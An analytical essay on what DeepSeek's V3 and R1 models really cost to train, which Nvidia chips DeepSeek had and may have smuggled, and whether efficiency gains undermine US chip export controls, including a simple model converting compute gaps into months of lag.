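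In January, Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was keeping R1's compute secret because the number would show that it had more chips than people thought. The figures from September, 512 chips for less than twelve days, don't support that suspicion. But they come from DeepSeek, and a check like the one on V3's GPU-hours would be much less precise, because reinforcement learning uses a smaller and less predictable share of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent.

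### Experiments, staff and data

The final run seems to have gone smoothly, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to restart from an earlier version of the model. Any earlier failed runs would count as prior research, and DeepSeek gives no figure for them or for its experiments. Allen speaks of hundreds of experiments.

For the larger of its two 8-bit trials, DeepSeek trained the same 230-billion-parameter model twice, once in 8 bits and once in 16. If the model used the same share of its parameters for each token as V3 does, the two runs together needed nearly 5 percent of V3's arithmetic. That would cost about $250,000, almost as much as the $294,000 published for R1.

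Both figures also exclude staff costs. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees and had heard of offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates. Even at a guessed average of $100,000 each, 150 people would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times the cost of V3's final run. Some of them spent months developing latent attention, which both V2 and V3 use, so their cost shouldn't all be assigned to one model.

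Data is the least documented item. DeepSeek gives no cost for collecting and cleaning V3's 14.8 trillion tokens.

Some published estimates seem to include costs like these without making that clear. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The final run alone can't have cost that much if the GPU-hour count is right, because even $20 million would mean paying more than $7 an hour to rent each GPU.

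### SemiAnalysis's estimate for the chips

A company that owns chips pays for them whether or not it uses them. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them costs another $944 million. Allen notes that the $1.6 billion excludes data center construction. Neither estimate includes salaries.

Patel and colleagues based the estimate on a count of about 60,000 chips of several types, applying their own figures for server and operating costs. Allen says the count relies on anonymous industry sources. SemiAnalysis has not published its calculations and refers readers to its Accelerator Model for the details. Patel and colleagues were surer of a much lower figure, saying they were "confident" that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware over its history.

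DeepSeek uses the chips to run experiments and serve its users, and shares them with High-Flyer, which uses them for trading. Even if $1.6 billion is correct, it is the price of a computing fleet, not of V3 or R1.

The estimate is compatible with the $5.6 million figure. If the 60,000 chips ran continuously for four years, they would provide 2.1 billion GPU-hours at a total cost of about $2.5 billion, or $1.20 an hour, which is less than the rent DeepSeek assumed. V3's final run would use 0.13 percent of those hours.

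The servers in the estimate cost about $27,000 per chip. At that price, a newcomer repeating V3's training run on its own hardware would have to spend about $55 million on servers with 2,048 chips. That is about ten times the $5.6 million figure, but the newcomer could keep using the servers for years.

### Comparing DeepSeek with American labs

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is the best public estimate of how an American lab's research compute divides between final runs and everything else. Epoch AI used press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These gave $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

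Epoch AI then estimated the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. Denain and Wu report that the final runs together made up 9.6 percent of the $5 billion.

They found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it falls to about 12 percent without the company's video models. If followers need fewer experiments than leaders, final runs should take a larger share of followers' compute. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's doesn't.

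If DeepSeek's share was between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, the $5.86 million for V3 and R1 would imply $26 million to $61 million of research compute. This estimate is rough, and it understates DeepSeek's total research compute at the time because the company also had other models to train.

SemiAnalysis's estimate comes to about $640 million a year over four years. The V3 and R1 figures together would be less than 1 percent of one year's cost, a far smaller share than final training runs made up at the other three companies. Perhaps most of the chips were being used to serve users or trade for High-Flyer, or were still on order. SemiAnalysis may also have counted too many chips.

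GPT-4o, which V3 roughly matched, is the natural comparison for the cost of a single final run. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 to 15 times as much as V3. At V3's cost per operation, that would be $16 million to $80 million. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. V3's final run was probably several times cheaper than those of the American models it competed with, but not a hundred times cheaper. GPT-4o was also seven months older. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, the cost would fall by more than half in seven months.

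A cheap final training run doesn't necessarily mean cheap development. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more to develop it, because the company's yearly research compute was growing from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. A company's total expenses are higher still. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's at about $9.7 billion for 2025, which should be compared only with DeepSeek's total spending for a year, a figure DeepSeek's papers don't give.

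| Claim | Assessment |
|---|---|
| V3's final run was worth about $5.6 million in chip rent | Accurate, if DeepSeek reported its GPU-hours honestly |
| R1 cost $294,000 to train | Misreading, because it leaves out V3 Base |
| DeepSeek developed V3 or R1 for under $6 million | Misreading, because it leaves out experiments, staff and data |
| DeepSeek hid the cost of its earlier research | Half right: it gave no figure, but it said that it had excluded this |
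| V3 cost $1.6 billion | Misreading of an estimate for all of DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's servers |
| Those servers cost $1.6 billion | Outsiders cannot check this |
| DeepSeek needs less research compute than American labs for the same progress | Outsiders cannot check this without DeepSeek's accounts |

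## Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3 and 512 to train R1, but it and High-Flyer had many more chips. Outsiders disagree about how many, and about whether DeepSeek obtained some illegally. This matters because DeepSeek's success would be evidence of something quite different if it depended on smuggled chips rather than chips that anyone in China could buy.

### A100s from before the controls

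High-Flyer was an early user of AI in trading. According to Patel and colleagues, it experimented with clusters of thousands of chips, then bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021. The first US chip controls came a year later. According to a congressional investigation reported by CyberScoop, High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023, put at least $420 million into it and gave it access to the A100 cluster, called Firefly.

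DeepSeek has itself mentioned having these 10,000 chips (Kahn 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*), and nobody seriously disputes the claim. It inherited useful practices along with the hardware. Allen points out that trading firms often run their own data centers and do a lot of research on making them faster.

### H800s and H20s bought while they were legal

Nvidia could sell H800s to China for about a year, until October 2023. Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek has access to around 10,000 of them, but DeepSeek has documented only the 2,048 in V3's cluster. Its engineers blamed regulatory constraints for the cluster's small size, which is a little odd if they had 8,000 more H800s. The most likely explanation is that the others were being used for other work or were in different places, since DeepSeek keeps its chips at several sites.

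There is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of V3's techniques are ideal for chips with slow connections. Allen concludes that DeepSeek probably has many H800s and that a model as good as V3 can be trained on them alone, but he adds that this doesn't rule out other chips elsewhere in the company. DeepSeek would also have a motive to hide any H100s, because disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of US law.

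Internal Nvidia records also give DeepSeek's figure for V3's full training, 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, but they may not be independent support for it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), quoted the records in a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, which he wrote to show that Nvidia had helped a company with military ties. His committee had obtained them from Nvidia. The sentence he quoted appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's technical report, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it. The records are better evidence for Moolenaar's other point, that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek to train more efficiently.

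After October 2023, the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Allen gives SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's H20s as 30,000. Patel and colleagues refer to "orders for many more", so some of these may not have arrived by January 2025. Nvidia could sell H20s to China without a licence until 15 April 2025, when the Trump administration told the company that it would need one. Huot-Marchand (2025) reports in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion that quarter.

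### Why 50,000 Hopper chips are not 50,000 H100s

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had secretly obtained access to 50,000 H100s. Kahn reported the claim as unconfirmed. A few days later, Patel and colleagues put the number at around 50,000 Hopper chips and warned that some people had confused this with 50,000 H100s.

Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They differ so much that a combined count is not very informative. The table uses SemiAnalysis's estimates, as Allen lists them, and converts each group into the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

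| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China | Equivalent in H100s | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until 2022 | 3,200 | Documented |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 | 2,048 documented, the rest estimated |
| H20 | 30,000 | Without a licence until April 2025 | 4,500 | Estimated, perhaps partly on order |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never | 10,000 | Alleged |

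The 50,000 Hopper chips have the arithmetic capacity of about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang's version implies. Generating answers depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and by that measure the same chips are equivalent to about 56,000 H100s. The chips DeepSeek supposedly had were therefore much better suited to serving users than to training models.

Even if SemiAnalysis is right about every chip, DeepSeek's whole fleet, including the A100s, had little more than a quarter of the arithmetic capacity of Colossus, a single cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Tennessee. Without the alleged H100s, the fraction falls to less than a fifth.

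### The H100 allegations of 2025

American politicians began accusing DeepSeek of evading the controls within days of R1's release. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and "found their ways around" the rules, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). He didn't specify which chips, and DeepSeek could legally have bought large numbers of H800s in 2023.

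Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley were more careful, writing in a February 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that DeepSeek had needed H800s and "possibly" H100s. They called the company an export control failure mainly because the Commerce Department had been slow to ban the H800, a complaint that holds even if DeepSeek never owned an illegal chip. They blamed the delay on corporate lobbying.

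The most prominent accusation came from the House Select Committee on 16 April 2025. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said that DeepSeek had "reportedly" used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been" obtained by circumventing the controls. Claims Journal (2025) traces the number to SemiAnalysis, whose figures of 50,000 Hopper chips and 10,000 A100s add up to 60,000.

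The committee went further than its source in two ways. It described the 60,000 chips as used to develop DeepSeek, but SemiAnalysis's estimate covered everything DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared, including chips for trading and for answering users. And by SemiAnalysis's breakdown, five in six of the chips were types that Nvidia could legally sell to China at some point, while the other 10,000 were H100s, which it could never legally sell there.

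Nine days later, the committee's weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), omitted the earlier hedges and said the report had revealed chips "illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other vendors. In response to the report, Nvidia said it followed the government's directions "to the letter". DeepSeek did not respond to Huot-Marchand's request for comment.

In June, a senior State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. The official declined to say whether it had succeeded. NDTV carried the story under the headline *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which is more definite than the official's words support.

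Three other people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s acquired after the ban, but far fewer than Wang's figure of 50,000. Reuters could not verify a number. Nvidia said that, according to its review, DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". DeepSeek did not answer questions about its chips.

These accounts can both be true, because Nvidia was describing the chips DeepSeek used and Reuters' sources were describing the chips it had. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s and kept some H100s for other work. The timing is also plausible, since Allen's industry sources described large-scale smuggling of H100s into China by early 2024, months before V3's training. Allen mentions Chinese news reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s as well, but DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* lists only H800s for that run.

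In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but Reuters did not report that prosecutors had named DeepSeek as the buyer.

DeepSeek probably has some H100s, since SemiAnalysis and Reuters' sources both say it does. But these sources are all anonymous and could be repeating one another, and no one has produced a document or a chip as proof. The figure of 10,000 is SemiAnalysis's estimate alone.

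### The Blackwell allegations

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper, and the United States has never allowed its sale to China. On 10 December 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) notes that the sources were unnamed. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the data centers the report described but would follow up any tip, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

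In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official backed up the main claim, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. Reuters called the statement a confirmation, but without knowing its basis we can't tell whether it was independent of The Information's sources.

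The first technical evidence came on 12 November 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that six Chinese models released since April contain numerical patterns that match Blackwell chips. They include V4-Flash and at least one other DeepSeek model. The rest come from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

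The method relies on the random numbers that a developer fills a model with before training. Software generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed. A chip produces many of them in parallel, and their arrangement depends on how many threads, or parallel streams of calculation, it runs. Training changes the numbers, but faint traces of the original values can survive in the published model. DePue's team recovered such traces and searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced them. For V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the team also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

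Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper chips. This is consistent with DeepSeek's account of V3 and R1, but it can't settle the dispute over H100s, because an H800 is an H100 with slower links and both should leave the same traces.

DePue says the patterns identify the hardware that created the initial values, and that they support the inference about training but don't prove it. The inference is reasonable because developers normally create the initial values at the start of a training run, on the same machines. In *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (2026), Owen adds that the researchers ruled out a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD for only one of the models. Owen also stresses that the fingerprint can't be used to determine where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law.

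DeepSeek might have rented the chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) mentions overseas data centers as one possible source. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese companies could legally use restricted chips remotely in most countries, provided they were not on a US trade blacklist. The State Department official had said that DeepSeek was seeking this kind of access in Southeast Asia.

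DeepSeek therefore probably used Blackwells for V4. The claim that the chips were in China, and so had been smuggled, depends on The Information's unnamed sources and one anonymous official. Nobody outside DeepSeek and perhaps the US government knows how many there were, or how much of V4's training ran on them.

Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's main trade blacklist, would have closed the rental route, but officials had not put it on any such list by June 2025. In November 2026 the department added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names all seven, and DeepSeek isn't among them. The department cited a "significant risk" that these companies would divert chips, but did not assert that they had. Whether a company is listed therefore doesn't establish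 whether it has diverted chips.

### What the origin of the chips implies

Where DeepSeek got its chips suggests explanations for V3 other than clever engineering. People who call the model proof that the controls failed usually mean that such engineering made the chips unnecessary.

The A100s suggest that export controls work with a delay. A ban on sales can't remove chips that a company already owns, so its effect appears only as those chips age and rivals buy better ones, which can take a long time. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. If High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s had run at 35 percent of their peak, as the H800s that trained V3 did, they would have completed V3's pretraining in about five weeks. In practice it would have taken longer, because the A100 can't speed up training with V3's 8-bit format. But even at half that efficiency, they would have finished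 in about ten weeks, so even a perfectly written rule in October 2022 might not have prevented V3.

The H800s are evidence that the threshold was badly set. Warren and Hawley's criticism applies to them, although Allen puts more weight on a misjudgment of how quickly Nvidia could adapt. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips from before the government corrected the threshold, so we can't judge from its success how well the corrected rule works.

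H20s are harder to classify, because the 2023 rule left them available by design. At the same 35 percent of peak, 30,000 of them could have pretrained V3 in about 25 days. No one has reported that DeepSeek tried this. If it had, the result would have been due partly to efficiency and partly to a rule that limited each chip's performance but not how many chips a company could buy.

If DeepSeek smuggled H100s or Blackwells, the weakness is in enforcement. Drawing on Wang's claim, Kahn suggested that the problem might be the implementation of the controls rather than the policy. Saif Khan, a former White House official quoted by Reuters, went further and argued that reliance on smuggled Blackwells shows how short China is of its own chips. This is persuasive up to a point, since a lab that could do equally well without the best chips would have little reason to risk smuggling them. If DeepSeek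 rented Blackwells instead, that would also be a sign of demand for better chips, but the weakness would be in what the rules covered.

A defender of the controls can use this kind of reasoning to explain away any Chinese success as the result of old stock, a loophole or a crime. But if Chinese labs keep finding good chips by one route or another, the controls are a poor brake in practice, even if each failure has a different cause. The explanations also weaken with time. Old A100s, for example, could account for a good model in 2024 much better than for one in 2026.

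To show that efficiency defeats the controls, a Chinese lab would have to match its American contemporaries using only chips the rules still allow, in the quantities it can get. V3 and R1 don't meet that test, because DeepSeek trained them on H800s, which were no longer for sale by then. V4 doesn't meet it either if DeepSeek trained it on Blackwells.

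## January 2025: had efficiency made the controls pointless?

The argument that better software defeats chip controls is slightly older than V3. Three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made it in November 2024, with the Chinese internet company Tencent as their example. R1 brought the same argument to a much larger audience two months later. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, and the commentators who came after them relied on four claims:

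1. The purpose of the controls was to keep Chinese labs from building advanced models.
2. Chinese labs have built such models anyway, on chips that the rules allow.
3. Better software made this possible, and software will keep improving.
4. Whenever Washington tightens the rules, Nvidia designs another chip just under the limit.

If all four are true, the controls cost American companies sales and do little to slow China.

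### The critics' evidence

*DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from CSIS, the think tank where Allen works, described R1's release as "contrary to what export controls promised". The 2022 and 2023 rules contain no such promise. But Sullivan had asked for as large a lead as possible, and three other Chinese labs announced models that January that they said could match OpenAI's o1. The critics' argument was therefore reasonable if the controls were meant to secure a long lead.

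The claim about permitted chips depended on Tencent's model Hunyuan-Large. Tencent said in its documentation that it had used H20s. Gupta and colleagues also examined the training code, which uses Nvidia's own communication library, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a form of direct chip-to-chip transfer that Nvidia reserves for data-center products. These features rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards, but they would fit either an H20 or an H100. Tencent's statement is therefore the only evidence that the chips were H20s.

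Even if Tencent was telling the truth, "state of the art" needs qualifying. Gupta and colleagues compared Hunyuan-Large with the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2, not with the best closed American ones. They also wrote that the H20 has three quarters of the H100's performance, but its 16-bit arithmetic is only 15 percent as fast. The error makes Tencent's job look easier than it was. It also obscures the question of how many H20s Tencent needed, since the 2023 rule didn't cap the number.

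Gupta and colleagues listed the software methods that made Hunyuan-Large possible. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, trained the model partly in 16-bit numbers, and split it across many chips with a Microsoft library. On an A100, 16-bit training can be up to 2.5 times as fast as 32-bit training. But Google introduced the number format and Microsoft gave away the library. American labs had all of these methods too, so the methods can't close the gap between the two sides.

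*DeepSeek’s Disruption*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, went further, saying that cutting-edge AI was "no longer exclusively dependent" on massive computing resources and advanced chips. The word "exclusively" makes that claim true, but hardly anyone had denied it. Low prices probably did more to persuade people. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* rated V3 on a par with GPT-4o, and R1 with o1, "at a minor fraction of the price".

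The critics' strongest argument concerned Nvidia's redesigned chips. The H800 and H20 were both examples, and Gupta and colleagues added the RTX 4090D, a gaming card that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule restricted the ordinary 4090. They doubted that lower limits would help, because Chinese companies could still stockpile, smuggle or rent chips, and Huawei was making its own. They wanted the government to monitor Chinese models instead, and to train its own models on weak hardware to learn what a Chinese lab could do. That information would be useful, but collecting it wouldn't slow Chinese labs down.

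### Had the controls begun to work?

About a week after R1's release, Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute governance, and Sihao Huang replied that the real restrictions had begun only in October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could buy the H800, which was about as good as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Those companies were still running data centers from before that date, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang argued that the controls would be tested when the Chinese data centers needed replacing or expanding.

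They also expected the controls to do more harm to an industry than to any single training run. They estimated that AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute on running finished models. Running these models also helps the companies develop new ones, since they use the answers as training data.

Heim and Huang made a testable prediction. If the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips for training, they wrote, the controls would significantly affect China's best models. If not, they still expected the controls to limit deployment and the growth of Chinese companies.

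Amodei made a similar argument about numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He believed the controls had never been designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that a billion dollars' worth of trade can be hidden, but that hiding $100 billion is much harder.

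The two defences partly conflict. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially shorter of resources than American labs, while Heim and Huang called the compute gap its main constraint and cited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, in support. If Amodei was right, V3 is little guide to how a lab copes with scarcity, but the controls also hadn't achieved much yet. If Heim and Huang were right, V3 is more impressive because the controls were already hurting DeepSeek.

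### Was V3 cheaper than the trend predicted?

Developers have been getting more capability from each dollar for years, so a cheap model is surprising only if it beats that trend. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so he expected a model of the same quality to cost three to four times less by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than the best American models, by about as much as if it had been trained with half their compute. Together, these two factors meant that a model like V3 could cost about eight times less than those American models and still be "on trend".

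He put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $30 million, that is a little over five times V3's $5.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3 to 15 times V3's compute, and eight is also well inside that range.

The factor of two is the weakest number here. It is Amodei's own judgment of a competitor's model, he had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier, and V3 clearly beat Sonnet at mathematics. Without it, the trend accounts for a factor of three or four, and V3 might have been somewhat ahead. But the trend may also have been steeper than he guessed. In his own example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, did better on almost every benchmark and cost users a tenth as much, a price drop of more than sixfold a year. V3 was probably close to the trend, and any lead over it was small.

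That makes the shock of January 2025 look a bit odd. Allen's explanation is that some of DeepSeek's improvements were new and American firms already understood the others but had never disclosed them, so all of them looked new to the public. Amodei thought the real novelty was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings.

He was less impressed by R1. Labs had just begun to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning, and at that stage raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore build a good reasoning model if they started from a strong base model. He expected this to end as budgets grew. The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1 eight months later falls within the range he described.

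### Who gains from efficiency?

Amodei illustrated his main point with invented numbers. In his example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. If someone finds a method that doubles what each dollar buys, the 40 percent model costs $5 million and the 60 percent model costs $50 million.

Companies usually reinvest what they save through efficiency, but critics of the controls tend to look at the price of a fixed result, which has halved. In this example, each tenfold increase in budget adds 20 percentage points, so halving the price adds about 6 points at any budget. The lab with $10 million rises from 40 to 46 percent and the lab with $100 million from 60 to 66, so the gap between them stays at 20 points.

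Better methods let more developers reach a given capability, which Heim and Huang call the access effect. They also let those with the most compute reach further, which they call the performance effect. Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown had named both effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, more than a year before V3. Heim and Huang advised readers to be glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

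Which effect matters more depends on what the controls are for. If one copy of a model would be enough to help someone design a weapon, the main concern is how soon a Chinese lab can build it. Efficiency brings that date closer, and a relative American lead offers little protection. Mass surveillance, by contrast, requires running models on an enormous scale. Heim and Huang expected chip limits to be a significant barrier to surveillance, but less of one to uses that need only a single user. The Commerce Department had cited both weapons and surveillance, so the same gain in efficiency undermines its weapons aim much more than its surveillance aim.

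Many people also thought the controls had caused the efficiency. According to RAND, two of its researchers, Carter Price and Brien Alkire, believed that limits on chips had pushed firms such as DeepSeek to get more out of the chips they had. This is plausible, given the H800's influence on V3's design and the shift in Chinese research after 2022. But most of V3's techniques would have saved money on any chip, and Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for the innovation. Heim and Huang suggested that finding ways to use fewer chips may itself take a lot of chips, because it involves so much trial and error, and DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s to experiment with. Scarcity probably affected which problems DeepSeek worked on first, but nobody can say whether it made DeepSeek more inventive overall, because we can't observe the same company with unlimited chips.

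### Turning a chip gap into months

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a lab can double it by using twice as many chips or by finding a method that needs half as many. Suppose that American developers have R times as much effective compute as Chinese ones, and that effective compute on both sides grows by a factor of g each year. Chinese developers reach today's American level once growth has made up the factor R. If that takes L years, then g^L = R, and

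L = ln R / ln g.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives the best available estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, about sixfold a year. The paper puts models and benchmarks on one scale of capability. According to Epoch AI, it then uses data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement in the best models came from more compute and how much from better software.

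For a gap of R = 10, chosen as a round number, efficiency gains alone give g = 6 and a lag of 2.30 / 1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If physical compute also grows fourfold a year on both sides, g is 24 and the lag falls to about 9 months.

Fourfold growth is a plausible assumption. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You gives a fourfold rate for Anthropic and a threefold rate for OpenAI. Those figures measure spending, and a dollar buys more computing as chips improve. They also cover all of a company's compute, and the compute used in training runs may grow more slowly.

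| Gap in effective compute (R) | Lag if g = 6 (months) | Lag if g = 24 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 20.1 | 11.3 |
| 30 | 22.8 | 12.8 |

Each doubling of the gap delays Chinese developers by another 4.6 months in the slower case and 2.6 in the faster, so going from a twofold to a fourfold gap adds as much delay as going from tenfold to twentyfold. This is discouraging for a regulator, because adding another few months requires doubling the gap again.

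The model supports the critics on one point, that a given chip advantage is worth fewer months when methods improve faster. But the lag never reaches zero while R is above one, and a shorter lag doesn't mean the two sides are closer in capability. A nine-month lag at 24-fold growth and a fifteen-month lag at sixfold growth both amount to about a tenfold difference in effective compute.

Faster progress also doesn't reduce the advantage that more chips give in scale of use. If both sides run equally efficient models, the one with ten times as many chips can serve ten times as many users or agents, both this year and next.

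Suppose a Chinese lab discovers a method that makes its training three times as efficient, and keeps it secret. The effective gap shrinks from 10 to 3.3, and the lag falls from about 15 months to 8, or from about 9 to 4.5. To an outside observer, efficiency would seem to have made the chip controls ineffective. Once American labs adopt the method or find their own version, the gap returns to 10 and the lag to its original length. If the lab publishes the method straight away, as DeepSeek did with the methods behind V3, the effect may last only a few months.

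We can also use the model to estimate the effective gap from an observed lag. Allen's comparison of DeepSeek's January 2025 models with American ones from the previous summer implies a lag of roughly half a year, which corresponds to an effective gap of 2.4 if g is 6, and 4.9 if g is 24. We would expect such modest gaps if Heim and Huang were right that the chip controls had hardly begun to work, but also if DeepSeek's methods were unusually good, and we can't distinguish these explanations from a single lag.

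A series of lags would be more informative. The formula still works if the two sides grow at different rates, as long as g is the American rate and R is the gap at the time. Suppose American compute grows fourfold a year and Chinese compute twofold, while methods improve equally in both countries. R then doubles every year, and the lag grows by 2.6 months a year. If the controls work but with a delay, the lag should lengthen like this. If the lag stays the same for years while the gap in chips widens, something else must be making up for the shortage of chips.

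### How quickly do methods spread?

The model assumes everyone has equally good methods at any given time. DeepSeek helped make this true by publishing V3's architecture in detail and letting anyone download the parameters. Amodei predicted that American and Chinese labs would soon use whichever of DeepSeek's innovations they hadn't already discovered.

It's hard to check how much American labs borrowed from DeepSeek. Meta and OpenAI released mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 and gpt-oss, after V3, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because the design was years older than V3. Using latent attention or DeepSeek's 8-bit training would be better evidence, but the leading American labs don't publish enough about their closed models for outsiders to tell whether they use either. Allen said these labs already knew some of the methods, so they would also have gained less than everyone else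 from adopting them.

Ideas pass more slowly from American labs to Chinese ones, because American labs publish less. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind American labs in software efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, six months is a factor of about 2.4, so a tenfold gap in chips would become an effective gap of 24. This adds 6 months to the lag in the slower case and 3.4 in the faster. Distillation, by contrast, helps a follower catch up.

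Better model designs spread between labs more easily than better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. (This is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the Patel of SemiAnalysis.) Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model design made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Other labs can copy an architecture from a paper but not training text that the developer keeps private, and DeepSeek never released V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. If data matters this much, even a very open lab withholds much of its advantage.

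Multiplying the two gains gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold a year. Patel and Han looked only at pretraining and public methods, which probably explains some of the difference. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, while V3's pretraining used over 300,000 times as much.

### Gains that depend on scale

The size of a training run may matter because some methods help large runs much more than small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in a study of where algorithmic progress comes from. In a hypothetical example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), switching to a mixture-of-experts model makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

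This puts a country with fewer chips further behind, even if every method is public. If the benefit in Davidson's example rises smoothly with size, a lab limited to 10^24 FLOP gains a factor of 3.1, while a rival with 10^25 gains a factor of 4. The tenfold gap in compute becomes an effective gap of about thirteenfold. That adds roughly one month to the lag in the faster case and nearly two in the slower. The lag could grow further, since a developer may use several such methods at once.

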